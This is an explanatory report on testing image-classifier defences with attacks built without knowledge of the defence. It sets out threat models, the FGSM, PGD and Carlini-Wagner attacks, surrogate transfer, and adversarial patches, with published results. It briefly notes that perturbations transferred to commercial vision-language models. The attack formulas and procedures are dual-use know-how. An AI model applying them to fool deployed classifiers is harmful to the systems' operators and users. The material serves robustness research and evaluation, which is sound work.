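# Testing image-classifier defences with attacks designed without knowledge of the defence

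## Image classifiers, attacks and what the attacker knows

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label, such as "truck" or "airplane", from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from a large set of pictures that people have labelled. Researchers often test them on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes.

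A network for CIFAR-10 computes ten numbers called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive scores that add up to one. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the scores are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest score. Changing the pixels slightly shifts the scores slightly, but the label changes only when another class gets the highest score. An attacker who can read the scores can therefore tell whether a change to the image is helping well before the label changes, while an attacker who sees only labels has much less information.

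An adversarial example, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define it, is an input that someone has designed specifically to force a machine learning system into an erroneous output. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use a narrower definition. They start from a natural image *x* with label *l* and look for an image *x′* that is close to *x* and has a different label. If any other label will do, the adversarial example is untargeted. If the attacker picks a label *t* in advance and needs exactly that one, it is targeted, which is the harder job: on CIFAR-10 an untargeted attacker can settle for any of nine wrong answers. (Some authors use "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples. Here it always refers to the label.)

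The idea is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004 work on spam filters, where a few well-chosen changes to an email's text could defeat the filter and leave the message readable. For images, the standard example is the road sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs among the well-known cases. Carlini and colleagues are less enthusiastic about this example, since few real attackers would profit from harming self-driving cars.

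### Limits on the attacker

Researchers fix in advance how much of an image the attacker may change. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a classifier that then returned "dog" would be correct. Two kinds of limit are most common.

Under the first, the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. The usual measure is the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value:

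$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and a common choice is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each stored value change by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each), and the attacker may change all of them at once. Some researchers measure the perturbation differently, for instance Carlini and Wagner, who use Euclidean distance. This measure adds up the squared changes over the whole image, so it permits a large change in one place if the rest stays nearly untouched.

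Whether 8/255 is small is debatable. It is the budget in the most commonly reported task of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls it unrealistically strong for the standard attack used there. Even simple detectors caught the resulting images almost every time, while other attack methods reached similar success rates and were much harder to detect. A detector may therefore score well more because the attack is easy to detect than because the detector is good.

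The second kind of limit confines the attacker to a small region but permits any content inside it. *PatchZero* (2022) distinguishes perturbation attacks, which manipulate the whole image, from patch attacks, which modify only a restricted part. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image covers 25 of 1,024 pixels, or 2.4%. Within the patch, a value can go from black to full brightness, about 32 times the change that the 8/255 budget allows. People can usually see a patch, but the limit leaves most of the image unchanged, so a person would still name the main object correctly.

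A defence's claimed robustness applies under one limit or the other. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated limit has not broken the defence, though it may well show that the defence is of little use in practice. An example is a patch that gets past a detector of faint whole-image perturbations.

### The defended system

A defended system is a classifier combined with a defence. The defence may be a detector, which decides whether to accept an image, or a pre-processing step, which alters the image before classification to try to destroy any changes the attacker made.

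Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, formally defines the first type. He treats the classifier and detector as one function with an extra output, ⊥, which means "rejected". Such a system is robust on an image *x* with true label *y* if it classifies the clean image correctly and returns either *y* or ⊥ for every altered image within distance ε of *x*. The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything, because rejecting a clean image counts as an error. The share of clean images that a detector flags is its false positive rate.

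That definition covers every altered image within reach. An attack designed without knowledge of the detector tries only a few of them, the ones that looked promising on some other model. Even if the system rejects all of those, the others remain untested.

Tramèr also proves that letting a defence reject images helps less than one might expect. If a detector is robust up to distance ε and an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2, a classifier can search all images within ε/2 of the attacked one for any that the detector accepts, and return the detector's label for it. The search must succeed because the clean original, which the detector accepts, is within range. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, so the label must be right. The search is far too slow to run in practice, but it shows that, speed aside, a claim of robust detection at 8/255 is as strong as a claim of robust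 classification at 4/255.

The pre-processing defence *PatchZero* finds a suspected patch and blanks it out. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) uses pre-processing to detect attacks. It covers part of the image at one position after another, classifies each covered version, and treats a cluster of agreeing minority predictions as a sign of attack. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) trains a separate classifier on images altered by each of many transformations, such as rotations, shifts and denoising, and combines the classifiers' outputs by voting or averaging.

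In this report, "undefended classifier" means the classifier without its detector or other protection. Meng and colleagues call this original network, trained on unaltered images, the undefended model. If the detector is a separate program, removing it leaves the undefended classifier. But one defence that Carlini and Wagner examine retrains the network with an additional class for adversarial examples, so the undefended classifier is an earlier network that the defender has replaced. *ATHENA* is similar, since its votes come from networks with their own weights. An attack that works on the undefended classifier may fail on such a system because it was made for a different network, which has little to do with detection.

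### Knowledge of the classifier, knowledge of the defence

An attack is usually called "white-box" if the attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, and "black-box" if the attacker has no such knowledge, though a black-box attacker may be able to submit images and see the outputs. These terms work well enough for a single model but are ambiguous for a defended system, because an attacker can know every weight of the classifier and nothing about the defence.

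A white-box attack on a classifier can still be blind to the defences it is tested against, which is easy to miss. *IAP* (2025), a paper on inconspicuous patches, is an example. Its patch attack is white-box because it has access to the model's parameters. To test the attack against six patch defences, the researchers made the patches beforehand on the target classifier, aiming for the label "toaster", and then ran the finished images through each defence.

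Carlini and Wagner distinguish three threat models, or descriptions of what an attacker wants, can do and knows. The zero-knowledge adversary builds adversarial examples on the unsecured classifier, unaware that there is a detector. The perfect-knowledge adversary knows the detection scheme and its parameters, and tries to get past both the classifier and the detector. The limited-knowledge adversary knows the scheme and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data, so must train a substitute and practise on that. The table adds a fourth attacker, who does not have even the classifier.

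| Attacker | Knowledge of the classifier | Knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Every weight | None, not even that it exists |
| Limited-knowledge | Every weight, if the detector is a separate model | The scheme and its training method, but not its parameters |
| Perfect-knowledge | Every weight | Everything, parameters included |
| Attacker with only a surrogate model | A stand-in for the real one | None |

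The attackers in the first and last rows both have no knowledge of the defence, but the first has a large advantage over the last. Carlini and Wagner also use the three threat models in a fixed order, starting with zero knowledge, then perfect knowledge, then limited knowledge. A system that fails against the zero-knowledge adversary will also fail against the others, because a better-informed attacker can ignore the extra information and mount the same attack. The limited-knowledge test is interesting only if the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded.

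The history of the label "zero-knowledge" is confused. Carlini and Wagner present their three models as following a 2013 paper by Biggio and others, and Carlini and colleagues credit that paper with the zero-knowledge model, which they call a bare minimum that no defence should boast of passing. But the online version of the paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), describes only perfect and limited knowledge of the classifier. One of its main test cases was software that detects malicious PDF files. The classifier in such software is itself the defence, so a single scale of knowledge was enough. A second scale became necessary only when researchers began to put detectors in front of classifiers that did some other job.

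Biggio and Roli also use "zero-knowledge", but with a nearly opposite meaning. Their zero-knowledge attacker has no substantial knowledge of the classifier's features, learning algorithm or training data, and relies on the classifier's outputs when queried. They add that the attacker's knowledge is never quite zero, because anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and roughly what kind of pictures it was trained on. The same term can therefore describe an attacker who has all of the classifier's weights or one who has none of them. Meng and colleagues follow Carlini and Wagner, and state that their zero-knowledge attacker knows the exact architecture and parameters of the undefended model.

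### What "adaptive" means

In most papers on defences, an adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) defines it as an attack "designed with full knowledge of the defense mechanism". In *USAD* (2026), the adaptive attacker has full access to both the classifier and the detector, and searches for changes that raise the classifier's error while lowering the statistic the detector relies on. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) contrasts "adaptive" with "oblivious", meaning oblivious to the detector.

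The everyday sense of "adaptive" is broader. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), for example, uses "adaptively" to describe querying a model by choosing each input based on earlier responses. In this sense, many attacks designed without knowledge of a defence are adaptive. They may compute a new perturbation for each image, minimise a loss based on a given classifier's scores step by step, or revise a candidate after every response. Carlini and Wagner's own zero-knowledge attack does the first two, so readers who take "non-adaptive" to mean a fixed, ready-made pattern will badly underestimate it.

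Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, use separate words for the two senses of "adaptive". An attack is "adapted" if it incorporates full knowledge of how a defence works and the means to get round it, which is what the field usually calls adaptive. It is "adaptive", or "self-adaptive", if it retunes itself according to how the target system responds. Their example is an attack that sees only labels and faces a defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries. The attack is adapted if it is given the ability to rotate and shift its queries, and self-adaptive if it adjusts the amount of rotation and its step sizes as responses come in. The distinction is a good one, but "adapted" and "adaptive" are easy to confuse, and most of the literature ignores the difference.

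A plainer pair of terms comes from Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, who propose a detector of their own and describe attacks on it as defence-unaware or defence-aware. Write *M* for the classifier, *D* for the detector and δ for the perturbation. The defence-unaware attacker has full access to *M*, has no knowledge of *D*, and needs only

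$$M(x+\delta) \ne y, \qquad \|\delta\| < \epsilon$$

The defence-aware attacker must meet both conditions and also $D(x+\delta) = D(x)$, which means that the detector's output must be the same for the attacked image as for the clean one. Wang and colleagues say that most related work assumes the defence-unaware case.

From here on, a defence-unaware attack is one built without using information about the defence, whatever its designer knows about the classifier. Such attacks are also called "oblivious", "non-adaptive" or, in Carlini and Wagner's sense, "zero-knowledge". A defence-aware attack is one designed using knowledge of the specific defence, which is normally what "adaptive attack" means when a paper uses the term. These terms describe how the attack was built, so a researcher who invents a detector and knows it thoroughly still runs a defence-unaware test if the attack images come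 from a standard method applied to the undefended classifier.

Query feedback can blur the line between attacks that are aware of a defence and attacks that aren't. If the replies come from the undefended classifier or a surrogate, the attack remains unaware. If they come from the defended system, each rejection reveals a little about the defence, and an attack can learn from it even if nobody has read the defender's paper. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe an attack named OARS that got past a query-monitoring defence this way. A tester who runs fifty finished images through a detector and reports the three that passed is also using feedback from the defence, because the images were selected by the detector's verdicts, even though no pixels were changed in response to them.

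## Perturbations optimised on an undefended or surrogate model

Most defence-unaware attacks on image classifiers use the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on an image. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the true label. If that score is 0.67, the loss is about 0.4. The gradient with respect to the image has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute all the entries in one backward pass. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to change them and lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

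### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest attack of this kind:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here *f* is the undefended classifier, *y* the true label and *L* the loss. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in that direction. Ignoring the sizes of the entries makes sense because the L-infinity limit applies to each pixel value separately. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces *y* with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

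On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images attacked this way with ε = 0.25. This ε is about eight times the 8/255 budget, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and people can still read them.

### What optimisation buys

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the success of such a crude method with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each input by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. If the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, every change pushes the score the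 same way:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the score is the lead of one logit over another, a shift of 5.9 multiplies the ratio of the two softmax scores by about 365. Now suppose the attacker tosses a coin for the direction of each change. The expected effect on the score is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015$$

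The aligned and random perturbations are equally large at every pixel and differ only in their signs, but the aligned one's effect is 388 times the standard deviation of the random one's. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST images with random changes of ±ε. It still misclassified 86.2% of the images made by the fast gradient sign method, so training with noise gave it almost no protection.

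An attacker who does not optimise can't make up the difference with larger random noise. Even if every input moved by its whole range in a random direction, the standard deviation of the change in score would be only 3.9. Partial alignment with the weights is far more useful. A pattern whose signs match the weights at 60% of the inputs and differ at the other 40% shifts the score by 20% of 5.9, or about 1.2, at the original 1/255 per input. Image content that the classifier already associates with another label can be partly aligned in this way without anyone computing a gradient. An attack without optimisation therefore needs larger or more meaningful changes, and in practice probably both.

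Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the explanation applies to them. Many networks are piecewise linear, with different effective weights in each region of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many such regions, more than a path in a random direction does, and concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along that path (a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10). These findings are compatible, because a line with many small bends can still be nearly straight overall. The figure of 388 is specific to the linear example, but aligned changes can add up, and random ones mostly cancel, without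 exact linearity.

### Projected gradient descent

A gradient describes the loss only near the image where the attacker computed it, so a single step of size ε can go wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents the multi-step version, projected gradient descent or PGD, as the more powerful attack:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}), y)\big)\Big)$$

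The attacker takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value of 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the gradient's sign is positive every time. The next step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the sign flips between steps, the value can reverse direction, which is impossible in a single step.

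PGD can get stuck at an image that no small step improves, even if better adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. Attackers therefore often run the search several times from random points near the original image and keep the best result. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), most attacks benefit from these restarts, especially against models trained for robustness. The attack stays defence-unaware as long as the attacker picks the best result by the undefended classifier's loss.

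### The Carlini-Wagner loss

PGD fixes the budget and raises the loss as far as it can. The attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for Euclidean distance looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label *t*:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

*Z* stands for the logits of the undefended classifier. Suppose they are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is the third class. The highest other logit exceeds the target's by 2, so ℓ = 2, and the search changes the pixels to close this gap. With κ = 0, ℓ stops falling once the target's logit ties for the highest, and from there only the distance term matters. With κ = 5, ℓ keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 above the next highest, which produces a more confident wrong answer but requires a larger perturbation.

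The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search. In their comparison of loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of this search per image, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round, although 1,000 steps would usually have given a similar result. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, they optimise a variable *w* and set the pixel to ½(tanh(*w*) + 1). They then round each value to one that an image file can store, and if rounding makes the attack fail, they adjust individual pixel values to restore it.

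"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven versions of the loss ℓ and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly recommended, was the worst. Some of the other losses did badly because they used softmax scores. When a network is confident about a clean image, the target's score barely responds to small changes, so the loss weight *c* must be enormous to start the search (about a million on average for one loss) and is then far too large once the search is under way. Using the logit gap avoids this problem. An attack can therefore fail because its loss is poor, even if the defence is ineffective.

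### Where knowledge of a defence would enter

All these formulas use only the outputs of the undefended classifier. Suppose the defender puts a pre-processing step *g* in front of that classifier. The defended system then computes *f*(*g*(*x*)), in the notation of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). A defence-aware attacker computes the gradient through both *g* and *f*. If *g* has no usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues run it normally in the forward pass and treat it as the identity in the backward pass, which is a fair approximation when *g*(*x*) is close to *x*. If *g* is random, they average the gradient over many random draws. A defence-unaware attacker uses the gradient of *f*(*x*) alone, so it is left to chance whether the perturbation still causes a misclassification after *g* is applied.

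For a detector, the aware attacker could add a third term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta) + \lambda \cdot h(x+\delta)$$

The function *h* is positive when the detector would flag the image and zero otherwise, and λ sets its weight. A defence-unaware attack omits this term, so its objective does not favour a perturbation that the detector would miss over one that it would flag, if both fool the classifier equally well. If optimisation leaves traces that the detector measures, the objective does nothing to remove them.

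The missing terms can matter a great deal. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Using techniques like those above, Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the other partially.

### Transfer from a surrogate

The attacks so far use the weights of the undefended classifier. An attacker without them can train or download a surrogate for the same task, build the adversarial image on it without querying the target, and then send the finished image to the target. This works to the extent that the two models respond to the same changes. In the linear example, if the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's at 60% of the inputs, an attack that moves the surrogate's score by 5.9 moves the target's by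 about 1.2.

Goodfellow and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between an ordinary MNIST network and an adversarially trained one, meaning one trained on attacked images with their correct labels. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the attack images built on the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of those built on the ordinary network, but only 17.9% of those built on itself. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a sign of misleading gradients when an attacker without a model's weights does better than one with them, though the gap here is small.

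Carlini and Wagner used transfer to test defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the first one's softmax scores. Distillation had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They built adversarial examples on the undefended network with a high κ, the attack's confidence parameter, and these examples also fooled the distilled network. The attack used no knowledge of distillation, so a defence-unaware test was enough to refute the defence. They advise anyone proposing a defence to show that it stops this kind of transfer.

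How well attacks transfer depends heavily on the method. The largest comparison is in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the Wang and colleagues who used the term "defence-unaware"). They ran more than 100 attacks, mostly built on one ResNet-50, against seven other ordinary networks and five defences. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a perturbation budget of 16/255, and counted any wrong label as a success.

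The one-step fast gradient sign method fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of the images, and the iterated version fooled it on 99.6%. On the twelve models that the attacks had not seen, the one-step attack was more successful, averaging about 29% compared with about 22% for the iterated one. (The published averages, 30.3% and 27.7%, include the surrogate.) Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the extra steps exploit details that only the surrogate has. Later attacks reduce the problem by carrying over part of the previous step's direction, by averaging gradients over nearby images, or by computing gradients on resized, shifted or shuffled copies of the image. The best of these attacks, OPS, averaged 91.2% with the surrogate included. None of these methods requires information about a defence, so two defence-unaware attacks with the same surrogate and budget can differ greatly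 in strength.

An adversarially trained model had "attack success" of 40.0% under the one-step attack, 39.7% under the iterated one and 47.6% under one of the strongest gradient-based attacks. Such similar rates suggest that the model misclassifies many of these images without any attack, and the metric counts those errors too. Targeted attacks are less affected by this problem, because a model rarely picks one chosen label out of 1,000 by accident. Most targeted attacks almost never succeeded against four of the five defences. Several worked against the fifth, a denoiser, and OPS had success rates between 36% and 70% against all five. None of the five is a detector, so these results give little evidence of whether the images would have passed one.

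### Choosing a defended surrogate

Researchers usually build transfer attacks on undefended surrogates. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked what happens if the surrogate is defended. They ran nine attacks. On CIFAR-10, the budget was 8/255 and the targets were 12 undefended and 66 defended models. On ImageNet, the budget was 4/255 and the targets were 68 undefended and 17 defended models. The defended targets came from RobustBench. The surrogates were a separate set of defended and undefended models.

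With undefended surrogates, the attacks produced average error rates of 77.4% on the undefended CIFAR-10 targets and 14.8% on the defended ones, only slightly above the defended models' 12.3% error rate on clean images. Defended surrogates produced attacks that were weaker against undefended targets but stronger against defended ones. With VNI-FGSM, an iterated sign attack that uses momentum and gradients from nearby images, an undefended surrogate gave error rates of 85.6% on undefended targets and 15.7% on defended ones, while a defended surrogate gave 29.8% and 29.5%.

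Fenaux and colleagues use these measurements to set up a zero-sum game in which the attacker's payoff is the target model's error rate. The defender chooses whether to deploy a defended or an undefended model. The attacker chooses one of the nine attacks and whether to build it on a defended surrogate. They then compare this attacker with one who can choose the attack but must use an undefended surrogate.

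| Target's error rate (%) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Defended models, no attack | 12.28 | 28.34 |
| Attacker limited to undefended surrogates | 16.89 | 32.01 |
| Attacker free to choose the surrogate | 29.47 | 36.23 |
| Gain from free choice, in percentage points | 12.58 | 4.22 |

Fenaux and colleagues report gains of 12.58% and 4.22% in "accuracy degradation", but these are percentage-point increases in the total error rate, which includes clean errors. They also report that free choice makes the attack 3.73 times as damaging on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as damaging on ImageNet, ratios they calculate after subtracting the clean error rate. On CIFAR-10, the attack adds 17.19 percentage points of error with free choice and 4.61 without it.

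The title's claim about transparency rests on a different and much smaller number, the attacker's gain when the defender announces whether the model is defended. In the full game, this gain is zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. It is so small because the attacker's best strategy without the announcement is already to use a defended surrogate, always on CIFAR-10 and about 96% of the time on ImageNet. An attacker who does so by default is still defence-unaware, because the choice uses no information about the particular target. Attackers who know nothing about the defence can therefore do most of the extra damage, and a test that uses only undefended surrogates will miss it.

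Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar result for defended targets. They adversarially trained 36 architectures with one procedure, then used 8 smaller models as surrogates to attack 16 larger ones, with a budget of 16/255 on 2,000 ImageNet images. Adversarially trained targets were 48.09% accurate under attacks from ordinary surrogates but only 13.16% accurate under attacks from adversarially trained ones. This 35-point gap is far larger than the ImageNet gain in the game, but the budget was four times as large, and models trained by a single procedure may also share more weaknesses than models from many research groups.

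The two studies have conflicting results for undefended targets. Awad and colleagues found that robust surrogates were also better against these, leaving 26.58% accuracy compared with 32.88% for undefended surrogates, whereas Fenaux and colleagues found undefended surrogates far better on both datasets. The attacks, budgets and models all differ between the studies, and nobody has isolated the cause. There is good evidence for trying a defended surrogate against a defended target, but not for the claim that robust models are better surrogates in general.

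Perturbations also transfer to models other than research classifiers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used plain PGD on public image encoders to build perturbations that fooled closed commercial vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### What queries reveal

An attacker who can query the target does not need a surrogate. Score-based attacks use the numerical outputs, and decision-based attacks use only the labels. With scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by raising each pixel value slightly in turn and noting how the scores change. Each gradient takes 150,529 queries for the 150,528 inputs of the linear example, so practical attacks usually try random changes to many pixels at once and keep those that help.

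When an attacker queries the defended system, the returned scores are those of *f*(*g*(*x*)), so the gradient estimated from them includes the effect of *g*. An attacker can also use a detector's verdicts to locate its boundary. Starting with one accepted image and one rejected image, the attacker can submit the image halfway between them, keep the half in which the verdict changes, and repeat. Ten such queries reduce the interval containing the boundary to about a thousandth of its original length.

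Fenaux and colleagues argue that limits on the number of queries largely stop attackers who rely on queries, so they study transfer instead. But a limit that makes estimating gradients impractical may still allow a search of ten queries.

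## Adversarial patches

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack compute a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker must have the image before the classifier receives it. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed this requirement with a printable sticker that pushes a classifier towards one chosen label in many different scenes. In their demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana", with a score of 97%. After they put the sticker on the table, it returned "toaster", with a score of 99%.

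Researchers had fooled classifiers with physical objects before, such as patterned glasses that made face recognition software mistake the wearer for someone else. But each pair worked for only one face, seen from a fixed angle. The sticker requires no knowledge of the scene, and Brown and colleagues point out that one person could make it and share it online for others to print.

### The patch objective

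Brown and colleagues define an operator *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*). It applies a transformation *t*, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to the patch *p*, and pastes the result into the image *x* at location *l*, covering whatever was there. They then look for the patch

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\ t \sim T,\ l \sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here *ŷ* is the target label, *X* is a set of training images, and *T* and *L* are the ranges from which the attacker randomly draws transformations and locations. The symbol 𝔼 denotes the average over images, transformations and locations. The best patch is the one that gives the target label the highest average log-score.

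The logarithm penalises failures heavily. Suppose one patch gives the target a score of 0.99 on eight images out of ten and 0.001 on the other two. Its average log-score is −1.39. A second patch that gives the target a score of 0.6 on all ten images has an average log-score of −0.51, so it ranks higher under the objective, despite its lower score on eight of the images. It also fools the classifier on all ten, since a score above 0.5 is always the highest.

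Athalye, Engstrom and others had already introduced averaging over random changes, under the name Expectation over Transformation, to make 3D-printed objects that networks misclassify at many orientations and scales, such as a turtle classified as a rifle. Brown and colleagues added the average over images. Unlike averaging over a randomised defence's choices, averaging over scenes requires no knowledge of any defence.

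### One training loop

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Patch*, give the procedure line by line for a patch that has to fool three networks at once. The patch is 50 by 50 pixels, or 7,500 colour values, and starts as random noise. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. Take one of 20 training photographs, none of which shows the target class. Draw a random rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way and a random shift of up to 68 pixels from the centre along each axis.
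2. Paste the patch in, using a mask μ that is one where the patch goes and zero elsewhere: (1 − μ) ⊙ *x* + μ ⊙ *p*, where *p* is the rotated and shifted patch and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.
3. Run the result through each network, compute the cross-entropy loss for the target label, and compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the patch. The photograph and the networks stay fixed.
4. After all 20 photographs, average the 60 gradients and move the patch's values a step in the direction that lowers the loss.

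Pintor and colleagues repeat this round 5,000 times, so each patch takes 300,000 gradient computations. They keep the patch size constant, whereas Brown and colleagues also vary it.

### Universal and salient

A patch is universal if it works on many images. Averaging the gradient over images favours details that help against most backgrounds, because a detail that helps against only one contributes little to the average. Averaging over positions and rotations likewise favours patterns that still work when the patch is shifted or rotated.

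Brown and colleagues compare their universal patch with an attack that fools the classifier on most CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel, about 0.1% of the image. That attacker knows the classifier, accepts any wrong label and chooses a new pixel for each image. A patch has to be much larger to produce one specific label on unknown images and an unknown model.

The patch is also more salient to the network than anything else in the picture. Brown and colleagues think this follows from how researchers set up image classification. Photographs often contain several objects but carry only one correct label, so a network has to learn which object is the most prominent. An attacker who can choose pixels freely can produce content that is more prominent to the network than any real object. Their patches did much better than a photograph of a real toaster across a range of sizes, with 400 test images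 for each size. A patch made on four networks also worked on a fifth, held-out network. On a commercial image-recognition app, though, they saw some effect only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) describes a detector that looks for image regions with a strong influence on the label and checks whether those regions also change the labels of other images. An attack on a single image needs neither property to the same degree, because it only has to change that image's label and may fail on all others.

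### ImageNet-Patch, a fixed set of patches

Making a patch is slow and takes careful tuning, so Pintor and colleagues published ten finished patches, each for a different target label, among them "banana", "plate" and "electric guitar". They optimised the patches on three older networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet) and pasted each one, with random rotations and shifts, into the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs that RobustBench uses. This produced 50,000 attacked images, which anyone can run through a classifier or a detector without computing a gradient. The test is defence-unaware because the patches existed before the tester chose a defence.

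Everyone who uses the set of ten patches tests against the same attack, so results from different laboratories are comparable. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) reused the patches to measure the effect of position alone, because optimising new ones would also have changed their content.

The main drawback is that the patches work less well against networks that differ from the original three. The table gives some of Pintor and colleagues' results, in per cent.

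| Network | Used to make the patches | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Target label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2 | 11.3 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 69.7 | 28.9 | 43.1 |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0 | 9.4 | 61.0 |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7 | 54.1 | 1.7 |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6 | 41.2 | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | No | 64.1 | 48.6 | 0.3 |

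On the unfamiliar networks, the patches cause many errors but rarely the intended one. Some of those errors must come just from hiding part of the object. But the patches often raise the target label's score without making it the highest. On GoogLeNet, the target is among the five highest-scoring labels for 32.6% of the images.

The patches are weaker still against newer designs. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested them on vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and weigh the relations among them. The patches produced the target label on 46% of images with ResNet-18, but on 0.7% with the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny. A detector in front of such a transformer has almost no successful attacks to stop, so a low attack success rate would be little evidence that the detector works. Adding Gaussian noise to the patched images raised the rates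 to 78% on ResNet-18 and 4% on ViT-B/16, so the fixed patches can be made more effective without optimising them again.

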